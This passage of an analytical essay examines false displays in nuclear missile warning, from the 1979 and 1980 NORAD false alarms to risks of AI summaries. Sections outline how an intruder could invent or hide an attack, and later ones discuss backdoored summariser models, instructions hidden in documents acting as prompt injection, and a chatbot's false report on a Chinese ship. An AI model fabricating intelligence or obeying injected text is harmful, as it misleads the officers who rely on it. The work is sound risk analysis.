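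Threat assessment conferences could be quick. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that he was on the line within a minute and that the call ended after five minutes, once the officers knew that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

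Crews were used to explaining away odd signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Over the same eighteen months, officers called another 147 display conferences to look at possible threats to North America, and only four threat assessment conferences took place.

The picture on the consoles matters because American leaders can order a nuclear launch based on it before any incoming warhead explodes. Successive administrations have kept a prompt-launch approach, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and a directive from President Reagan listed launch on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain".

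### An exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated world war. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test used hundreds of artificial launch messages, which were supposed to stay on an off-line backup system. Some of them reached the live display. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a top-secret memorandum, which Odom forwarded under the heading *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

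Brown wrote that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The National Security Archive puts the total on the warning screens at 1,400 missiles. NORAD's computers automatically sent the same warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Brown conceded that the staff in Cheyenne Mountain could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that the false attack looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, which its designers had meant to simulate.

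The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, which exposed the false picture. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had direct lines from some of the sensors, spotted the contradiction within sixty seconds, and NORAD began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. Wright recounts that contact with the radar sites confirmed they had detected no attack. According to Brown, the final judgement came less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for the judgement and three for the duration of the false picture.

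In that time NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved.

The best-known story about that day, told by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, is doubtful. Gates wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A third call cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski was due to ring the President. The Archive repeated this story in 2012, but historians have since doubted it. It is also hard to reconcile with Brown's timetable, which leaves six minutes for all three calls.

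The cause is disputed. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, repeats the usual account that a technician accidentally loaded a training tape. The Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because software under test moved into the live display and nobody could explain how. NORAD later admitted it could not reproduce the failure. In March 1980 its commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both. NORAD's superiors had earlier refused its request for a separate test computer for lack of funds.

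### Twos in place of zeros

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later the number rose to 200, by the Archive's account. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles too.

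This time NORAD's own display was correct, and the fault was in the equipment that turned its findings into messages. To show that the lines worked, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so 000 became 002 or 200, and NORAD's staff could not see what their system was sending.

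| Display | 9 November 1979 | 3 and 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD's own warning display | False: a mass attack | Correct: no launches |
| NORAD's reports on screens at SAC and the Pentagon | False: the same mass attack | False: changing numbers that differed between posts |
| Displays fed directly by the sensors | Correct: no launches | Correct: no launches |

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the crews dismissed the June 1980 reports. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two reasons depend on the false data being implausible or inconsistent between posts. In 1979, the simulated attack was coherent and every post received the same warning, so crews had to rely mostly on the sensors. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers in June 1980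 checked the raw data, the sensor output before fusion or summary, and found no launches.

The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as was routine for such conferences. It then took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

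Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned at 3.38 p.m., and bomber crews started their engines again. Odom's White House memorandum from that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. Engineers then blamed the 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get it to fail again under test.

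NORAD removed missile counts from the test message and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. A test centre outside the mountain was meant to keep simulated attacks off the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. In 1985 GAO testified that false events had not stopped.

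Brown found this reassuring and told Carter that people had overridden the computers' mistakes, as the designers intended. The Archive contrasts this with the view of the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the same alarms could have turned out worse during a political crisis or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. The crews' record supports both men, because the crews were right every time but never had to decide while expecting a war.

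### Russia and China

Futter calls the data on accidents in other nuclear-armed states very limited, and two Russian cases make up much of what is public. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites produced a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a weather rocket off Norway that, according to the Arms Control Association, looked like the start of an American attack. President Yeltsin said he activated his mobile nuclear command system in response.

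In 1995 the radars correctly detected a rocket, but people misidentified it. An intruder could exploit that kind of error without tampering with a display, and comparing the display with the sensor data would not expose the error.

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system, in case an American strike killed the leadership. If set conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. The Archive notes that only declassified Russian records could show how the system developed. If something like it still operates, false reports of explosions or a false loss of contact would matter as much as a false launch warning.

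Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's network, like America's, as a vast Cold War system linking hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes. China has a much simpler one and no old hardware to work around, so it can adopt new technology quickly. A simpler system has fewer places for an intruder to hide, but it may give a crew fewer separate sources to compare.

### Inventing an attack and hiding one

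An intruder faking an intercontinental attack could start with false satellite reports alone. Real missiles would not come into radar view for several more minutes, so the absence of radar reports would not at first cast doubt on the attack. The Archive's older figures for satellite and BMEWS warning put this gap at 10 to 15 minutes. After that, the absence of radar reports would be evidence against an attack, so the intruder would need to fake those too. A fake submarine attack would require false radar reports much sooner.

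As at Natanz, the effect of false reports depends on where they enter the system. In 1979 and 1980 the errors arose in or after NORAD's computers, so the displays that took their data straight from the sensors stayed correct. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) lists the ground stations that process satellite data among the possible targets. A false launch report created there would reach SAC both directly and through NORAD, so SAC's two displays would agree. Their agreement wouldn't confirm the launch, just as two Natanz screens reading the same controller couldn't confirm each other. Only the radars or another source outside the satellite system could contradict them.

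Hiding a real launch is different because the intruder would have to remove the missile from the satellite reports, and then from the reports of every radar along its path, until the warhead landed.

| | Inventing an attack | Hiding a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite reports | False from the start | False from the start |
| Radar reports | False once the radars should see missiles | False once the radars would see the missile |
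| How long it must last | Until leaders act, perhaps minutes | Until impact, up to about 30 minutes |
| What the crew sees | Something no crew has met in reality | An ordinary quiet half-hour |
| What one true report does | Casts doubt on the attack | May be enough to start a conference |

A screen that showed no activity for half an hour would look normal. At the 1980 rate of about twelve display conferences a day, roughly three half-hours in four would pass without one if they came at random times. A screen that stayed empty all day would look very strange, but a missile's flight is much shorter than that.

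An alert now requires two independent kinds of sensor, so an intruder would have to falsify both to fake an attack. The same rule could make a real launch easier to hide, since silencing one kind might hold back the automatic alert. But people would still see the other sensor's data. In October 1979, for example, a false alarm off Oregon led to a threat assessment conference even though it came from a single radar.

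A shared processing computer weakens the two-sensor rule considerably. In a hypothetical case, if an intruder has a 1 in 100 chance of falsifying the satellite reports and a separate 1 in 100 chance of falsifying the radar reports, the chance of doing both is 1 in 10,000. If a computer combines the two feeds and the intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of controlling it, the total chance of a false double detection rises to about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the shared computer. A real system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, combines the raw feeds and characterises the threat in this way. A crew that saw only its output could not tell whether both sensors had detected an attack or a single shared failure had produced a false warning.

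Hart and Goldwater raised a third possibility, though they didn't have an intruder in mind. They asked whether controllers who were so good at recognising bad data could have handled a real attack that came straight after it. An intruder could send a series of crude false alarms that wouldn't need to convince anybody. After dismissing each one, the crews could become inclined to dismiss the next.

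### What the specialists fear

Futter divides attacks on nuclear systems into those that disable and those that enable a launch, and he puts deceiving early-warning systems in the second group. He quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann: "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." By that reasoning, the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that someone could cause one deliberately. However, these accidents prove only that a false attack can appear on the screens, not that an outsider could put it there at a chosen moment.

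Lindsay takes the danger seriously, but says the difficulty of getting remote access to these systems and controlling them secretly "cannot be overstated". He recommends varied sensors, spare links and a mixture of equipment, so that one piece of malware cannot work everywhere. For technical detail, he points to 2018 assessments by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Chatham House, a London institute. Futter lists a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, among the few earlier studies.

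In 2013 General Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that he was "very concerned" about a cyber attack on nuclear command and control. That same year he said he was confident that the systems had no significant vulnerability, but in another interview he admitted that "we don't know what we don't know".

Natanz was cut off from the internet, yet Stuxnet got in through people and their equipment. Futter thinks nuclear command systems are almost certainly cut off too, but that may not protect them. Their age is a better defence. Futter accepts that simpler systems are less exposed, and much American equipment dates from the Cold War, so an intruder would have to learn machines that few people still understand. Modernisation will gradually remove that defence, whatever else it improves, and Strategic Command wants AI in the new systems. Old equipment also fails without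 being attacked, as the chip did.

GAO complained in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically. This was a defect for engineers trying to keep the posts in step, but such differences are also an obstacle for an intruder who needs several posts to show the same false attack.

No intrusion into a nuclear warning display is publicly known, but this is limited evidence that none has happened, since both the intruder and a government that discovered it would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Governments have shown interest in related targets. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare and information operations to degrade Soviet nuclear and conventional control. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through spies and found it chilling.

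### Syria and Iran

The most commonly cited example of a false military picture is Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian nuclear site. In some accounts, Syrian radar operators saw an empty sky on their screens while the bombers flew in. Lindsay says only that the Israelis "reportedly" used cyber operations to disable the air defences, citing an aviation magazine's blog.

The difference matters because operators with dead radars know something is wrong, while operators shown a false empty sky do not. If the stronger version is true, it is the nearest known case to hiding a missile launch. Hiding aircraft is still easier, because an air-defence network does not have infrared satellites to contradict its radars. American statements in 2026 that Iran's sensor networks had been disrupted also describe blinding. Neither case is good evidence that anyone has shown a warning crew an invented attack.

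### How much carries over from Natanz?

The strongest parallel is in the test functions. Stuxnet used Siemens's own testing feature to overwrite a controller's inputs, and the false missile attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 came from software that engineers were using for testing. Warning centres make realistic simulations of missile attacks for exercises, and one of these fooled NORAD's staff for about a minute in 1979. An intruder could not replay a recording of a real mass missile attack, because there has never been one, but a stolen or misdirected exercise would spare them much of the work that went into Stuxnet's disguise.

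Most of the rest of Stuxnet's method would be harder to use against a warning console. Stuxnet's makers probably rehearsed on working centrifuges, and their code waited about a month for the right conditions before it began recording. It could then repeat the attack for as long as nobody understood it. Someone faking a missile attack would have one chance, because the first failure would send investigators through every computer on the path, as a failure did in 1980. Nobody outside the government has a replica of the whole network to practise on.

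A false attack would be easier to sustain than Stuxnet's deception in one respect, because it would not have to last through months of machines breaking. But it succeeds only if a President orders a nuclear launch on evidence that officers at several command posts are trying to disprove. In 1979, officers disproved a false warning in less than six minutes.

Motive also differs, because a government that faked a warning of a rival's attack could start a nuclear war in which it might itself be a target. A third country or a group with nothing to lose might accept that risk. The Global Zero commission on nuclear risk, which Futter quotes, worried about "unauthorized actors" of both kinds. But such actors would also be the least likely to have the access and knowledge needed.

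Hiding a launch makes more military sense, because it could delay a response until the first warheads had landed. It would not prevent a response, since missile submarines at sea would survive.

Lindsay suggests that a state could also set off a false alarm by accident, after breaking into a warning network to spy on it or to prepare to blind it in a war. Hackers make mistakes, and they may not understand how a tightly connected system will react to their code. Such an accident would require access to the network but not Stuxnet's ability to disguise what it was doing. The crew would have to work out what had happened during the kind of crisis that makes these intrusions more likely.

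## What changes when the operator reads an AI summary?

An AI summary is text or an assessment that a model produces from sensor or intelligence data and an operator reads in place of that data. An operator who relies on one is a step further from the sensor readings than the staff at Natanz were, and the summary can be wrong even when every sensor works and nobody has broken in. There is no public evidence that American missile-warning crews read such summaries today, but analysts elsewhere in the US military do. In the spring of 2026, American forces headed towards a Chinese ship because of a false summary.

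### What warning crews have now

Missile warning is already partly automatic. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2026) that people still interpret what comes in.

Machine learning could improve the filtering. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the U.S. Space Force that predicts whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. This kind of program, called a classifier, assigns each object to one of a few fixed categories. Engineers can test it on thousands of objects they have already identified and count its mistakes.

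Suppose such a filter discards 99 percent of harmless objects but also 1 percent of real missiles. Out of 1,000 harmless objects, it would leave the crew 10 to look at. It would discard about two missiles from an attack of 200, which would make little difference to the warning. If somebody fired a single missile, though, the crew would have a 1 in 100 chance of never seeing its track. The engineers can at least measure that risk and decide whether to accept it.

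In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for something much broader. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* request describes software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data would have to reach the operators' display within five seconds. The software would send alerts with confidence scores, either to people or straight into automated processes. It would also have to show its reasoning and keep provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what the software did to it.

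Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) adds that Northrop and the British company BAE have each partnered with an AI firm on missile defence. The Defense Innovation Unit's request covers missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear command. Bids closed on 24 September, so the software is still a proposal.

| Tool | What it gives the user | Public status in late 2026 |
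|---|---|---|
| Launch detection with preset thresholds | Alerts and tracks | In use |
| Northrop's filter for false tracks | A judgement on whether an object is a missile | In development in 2024 |
| The Defense Innovation Unit's fusion software | A combined picture and scored alerts | Requested in September 2026 |
| Chatbots and targeting software outside nuclear warning | Written assessments and suggested targets | In use |

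Officials have mostly answered worries about AI in nuclear systems by promising that a person will decide. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. That year China and the United States affirmed the importance of human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026).

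These promises do not cover what the person reads before deciding. At Natanz, people made the decisions throughout. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information, including AI in ordinary sensors and intelligence systems outside the nuclear chain.

The military may also use AI before there is any missile to detect. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a magazine commentary in The New Republic, argues that the military is adding AI to "left of launch" work, which aims to predict and prevent launches. If the commentary is right, the two-sensor rule would not help, because neither an infrared satellite nor a radar can confirm a missile that is still on the ground.

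### How a summary differs from a gauge

An engineer who doubts a pressure reading can check the gauge, but there is no gauge to check a summary against. To write a summary, a model has to select facts, state them with more or less certainty, and merge reports from several sources.

Suppose a warning centre receives these four reports within a minute.

| Source | Report (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Infrared satellite | One heat source, scoring 0.62 where the alert threshold is 0.60 |
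| Radar | No track, but a missile would not come into view for another eight minutes |
| Maintenance log | This week the same detector twice mistook sunlight on clouds for a heat source |
| Intelligence | The country has announced a test launch for today |

A model could write, "A satellite has detected a heat source above the alert threshold, and radar has not ruled out a launch," or it could write, "A detector with recent faults shows a weak signal on a day of planned testing, and radar does not confirm it." Both are true, but a crew would react to them very differently. The first omits the maintenance log and the announced test, and the second omits that the radar could not have seen a missile yet. Neither includes the score of 0.62, which would have shown the crew how close the call was.

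The crew cannot check the phrase "weak signal" against an instrument. They would have to read the four reports and judge for themselves, which is the work the summary was meant to save. They could easily do this with four reports, but not with four thousand. The same model may even write the first version on one run and the second on another, whereas a working gauge gives nearly the same number each time for the same pressure.

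Merging also hides how many independent sources there are. If the intelligence report was written from the satellite's data, a summary that describes the two as consistent presents one source as two.

A summary can be false because of the model's input, because someone has altered the model, because the model makes a mistake, or because a label such as "exercise" is lost along the way. Comparing the summary with the raw data exposes only some of these failures.

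| Cause | The raw data | What a comparison with the raw data shows |
|---|---|---|
| False inputs | False | Nothing wrong |
| Tampered model | True | The contradiction |
| Honest error or omission | True | The contradiction, if the crew looks at the right report |
| Lost label | Real-looking but fictional | The mistake, if the label is still on the original |

### False inputs, faithfully reported

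A summariser that took its data from the infected controller at Natanz would have received Stuxnet's recording, just as the alarm software did. It would have reported that the cascades were running normally, which would have been an accurate summary of its inputs.

An AI summary would probably have made Stuxnet's deception harder to spot. A summary of two hours of replayed data would have described the pressure as steady and left out the 21-second repetition, because summaries are meant to remove that sort of detail.

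During the later speed attack, a summariser would have received data showing rising failures but normal speeds. A sensible reading is that the machines were badly built, and Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers wanted the engineers to reach roughly that conclusion.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that armies will increasingly attack the data that military AI uses. These tools work better with more data, so militaries have a strong incentive to combine their own sensor data with commercial and public information. Stuxnet's makers needed people inside the plant to get at its readings. To get a false report to a model that reads public sources, an attacker may only need to publish forged documents or synthetic images. That would not put a missile on a radar screen, but it could change how a model interprets a missile that appears there.

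Inputs can also be false because nobody has updated them, as seems to have happened at Minab.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Agahi reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and Common Dreams reports at least 175 dead.

Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible, according to a *New York Times* account that Common Dreams relays. The strike was a targeting mistake made during attacks on an adjacent Iranian base. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites CNN's reporting that planners drew up the target list from outdated information and that the American command ignored a warning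 about the information's age. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a missed note that identified the building as a school.

AI's part is much less clear. The US military did use AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify targets, including the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data. Members of Congress asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter whether Maven had picked the school and whether a person had checked the target. In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on old geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

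The public findings on Minab do not go as far as Agahi, who treats it as proof of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. An out-of-date entry in a target list would also mislead a human planner with a paper map. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

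If AI did contribute, it may have done so by speeding up the work. A staff that approves thousands of targets has less time for each one and can more easily miss a note about a school. This would be a failure of the process around the software, and it could happen even if the software reproduced its data without error.

### A tampered model

An intruder could leave the sensors alone and alter the model that interprets their data, much as fast16 altered engineering programs. A tampered summariser might play down one country's launches or overstate another's, and otherwise work normally.

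The Defense Innovation Unit's request includes some protection against this, since bidders must document their models and training data for the government to evaluate. It also sensibly requires software with no serious publicly listed security flaws, but such lists record flaws in ordinary program code. A model deliberately trained to give a bad answer in one rare situation could easily pass this requirement. The request also favours companies that can keep retraining their models in service, and every round of retraining is another opportunity to feed in bad data.

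An intruder may not need access to the model. A language model processes instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence hidden in a document can work as a command. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites NIST's finding that instructions an AI agent comes across while working can change how it uses its tools. A document collected for its content could therefore change how the software handles everything else.

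Command posts that use copies of one model would also share its faults, so a tampered model could cause a common-mode failure. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal AI tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. If so, two agencies with differently named tools could get the same wrong answer from one underlying model, and each would take the other's report as confirmation.

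A tampered model leaves the raw data intact, so the direct sensor displays that exposed the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 would also contradict a false summary. There is no public evidence that tampering played a part at Minab or in the case of the Chinese ship.

### How often do summaries go wrong by themselves?

The best measurements of AI summaries come from medicine and news, because researchers there have access to both the summary and the original. Nobody has published comparable figures for military data.

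In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from medical consultation notes written by language models. About 1.5 percent of the sentences contained a hallucination, meaning something the consultation did not support. The omission rate was higher, at about 3.5 percent. But the clinicians rated 44 percent of the hallucinations as major errors, compared with 17 percent of the omissions.

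The 1.5 percent error rate applies to each sentence, so if errors fall at random, a ten-sentence summary has about a 14 percent chance of containing at least one invention. Asgari and colleagues also found that careful changes to the instructions brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. At least for routine material, human error rates are therefore a better standard for judging a model than a perfect record.

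Lost uncertainty is harder to count, but Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tried to do so in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the evidence. For example, a finding about the patients in one trial might become a claim about patients in general. Three of the models did this in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in human ones. In a warning centre, the equivalent would be a summary that reports a heat source that "may be a launch" as "a launch".

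Citations show a reader where to look, but the cited source may not support the statement. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, using 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of a statement and its cited source. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported by their own citations. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements had no support in the source.

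*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found something similar. Journalists at 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news, and 31 percent had serious sourcing problems. The questions were open, so the assistants had to find their own material, which is harder than summarizing a document they are given.

Companies have since replaced all the models these studies tested. The newest models may well do better, but Peters and Chin-Yee warn against assuming so, because the newer models in their test overgeneralised more than the older ones.

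The rates would also be hard to transfer to a missile warning because they describe ordinary material. Nearly every hour in a warning centre is quiet, so a model that always reported a quiet hour would score very well until an attack came. Nobody has data from a real mass attack to test on. The Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to use synthetic data and simulation in a bidder's favour, and these may be the only way to run such a test. But Blakely's detectors are a reminder that success in simulation may not carry over to real conditions.

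### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

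Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* describes how the report came about. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and answered that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

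Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, learned that a chatbot had produced it, and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

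This account rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The senators' letter calls the episode a "potential" hallucination, and they have asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both the ship and Minab. The model most likely made the error on its own, but this is not established, because a misleading manifest or a forged public record could in principle have produced the same wrong answer.

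The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. An analyst who reads a chatbot's answer knows that a chatbot wrote it, but once the answer was formatted as an intelligence report, its readers apparently could not tell which parts came from a manifest, an intercept or the model's own inference. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and that there is no common standard for verifying their output.

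Officials caught the error by checking the underlying intelligence, as the officers of 1979 did with their sensor data. They had more time because a ship moves slowly and the planners could choose when to board it, while officers warned of a missile can't control when it arrives.

One source told CNN that hallucinations had happened elsewhere in the intelligence community. The source gave no number, so it is hard to tell from this how common they are.

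### A lost label

The false attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 was a simulation that had leaked from its test system. AI summaries create a new way to mistake a simulation for a real attack, because a label such as "exercise" usually appears in a document's heading, and a model asked for the main points may keep the events and drop the heading.

Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which the organisers of a military exercise invent a missile strike. One AI assistant summarises it, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing while looking for background and proposes an urgent response. Somewhere in this process, the label identifying the strike as part of an exercise is lost. An officer now has three documents that agree, but all of them derive from the same invented strike.

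Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a strike has taken place, and that a report of a strike is ten times as likely if one has taken place as if none has. One report raises the chance to about 9 percent, and three independent reports would raise it to about 91 percent. Three copies of the same report leave it at 9 percent, but an officer who can't see that they are copies will act as if it were 91 percent.

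NATO used an AI tool in September 2026 to develop material for exercises, and in October it finished a simulated defence of the alliance with about 8,000 participants. The US Army was testing AI planning tools with British and Polish partners at about the same time. Neither NATO nor the US Army reported any leak of fictional events into real operations. But the risk of such a leak is growing, because AI makes convincing fictional reports easy to produce and puts them in file systems that other AI tools search for background.

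A false missile warning is easier to expose than a false written intelligence report, because satellites and radars would show no missile, as in 1979. No sensor detects most of the events that appear in such reports, such as an order to disperse bombers or a general's change of plans.

### Why crews might want these tools anyway

Warning crews have more data than they can read, and the amount is growing. The Defense Innovation Unit expects its software to handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in ordinary conditions and bursts of about 5 gigabytes. Much of that would be imagery and video, but as plain text, 20 megabytes would fill about 10,000 pages. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) also argues that operators are overloaded. The company sells such systems, but the problem is real enough. A crew that ignores most of its data because there is too much also has a false picture.

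A model may also be good at detecting when sensors disagree. Agahi relays a suggestion that AI could look for unusual patterns that point to faulty equipment. The chip failure of June 1980 would have been easy to detect, because the command posts' screens disagreed with each other and with the sensors. A program monitoring all of these feeds could have displayed "probable equipment fault" within seconds, before anyone started a bomber's engines.

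Agahi also describes a proposal to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This could quickly rule out a cloud or a fire. But a country's newest missile might not match any known signature either, so a system that relies only on past examples could classify a real launch as a false alarm.

Software that reads many sources might even have helped at Natanz, where different people noticed the breakages and the extra gas in the dump system at different times. A tool that showed both next to the normal pressure readings might have led someone to ask why the readings stayed normal while the plant was in such bad condition.

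This works only if the tool receives something that the intruder has not falsified, and if it reports the disagreement to the crew instead of folding it into a single assessment. The Defense Innovation Unit's request requires confidence scores and provenance, which would help a crew see a conflict. But it also requires "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data is degraded. The unit presumably wants software that copes well with poor data, but a bidder could also meet that requirement with software that reports high confidence when the data doesn't justify it.

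## How often do people catch a false display or summary?

People often notice that something is wrong when their instruments contradict each other, especially if they know the equipment well. But they rarely suspect deception until someone mentions the possibility, and they are worst at noticing events that a normally reliable machine fails to report. The evidence comes from accidents and from small or artificial experiments with reactor operators, pilots, air traffic controllers, cadets and members of the public. None of the experiments tested a missile-warning crew.

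### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to let off excess pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it, but a lamp in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators trusted the lamp, and the leak lasted more than two hours.

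Nobody had tampered with the lamp, but its display was false because it showed the order sent to the valve as though it were the valve's actual position. Other instruments pointed to a leak. The pressure in the cooling system was falling, and the pipe that carried away whatever came through the valve was hot. But that pipe had already been hot for weeks because of a smaller leak, so the heat did not seem to be a sign of a new problem. The plant's procedures required staff to shut a backup valve when the pipe got too hot, but they had not done so.

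The rising water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, also seemed to support the lamp. Operators had learned to watch this level and to worry about the system filling up completely. But the valve was on top of the tank, and with a hole there, the level could rise while the reactor was losing water. Their training and procedures had not prepared them for that.

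The operators therefore cut the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This would have been appropriate if the plant had been in the condition they thought it was in. The Commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Instead, the metal casing failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

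The control room made it hard to work out what was happening. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to pick out the important ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point.

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so no serious harm followed, and neither the manufacturer nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told other plants what the operators should have done.

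### Silence and bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its silence, over other available evidence. It leads people to miss things the machine did not flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 student volunteers on a simulated flight. Half flew with instruments alone, and the other half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but made some mistakes. The volunteers without it did better, and according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the response rate of those with it was far lower.

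*Automation*, a related study, compared people's performance on the same events with and without a decision aid. It found that the aid modestly improved performance on events it handled correctly, but that people missed events because they had the aid, not because they were generally inattentive.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people catch 90 percent of events unaided. With an aid, they catch 95 percent of the events it reports but only 60 percent of those it misses. The aid then improves the overall result as long as it misses fewer than one event in seven. A pilot who deals with many small faults should probably accept that trade-off. It is worse for a missile-warning crew, whose main job is to catch one kind of event that may never happen.

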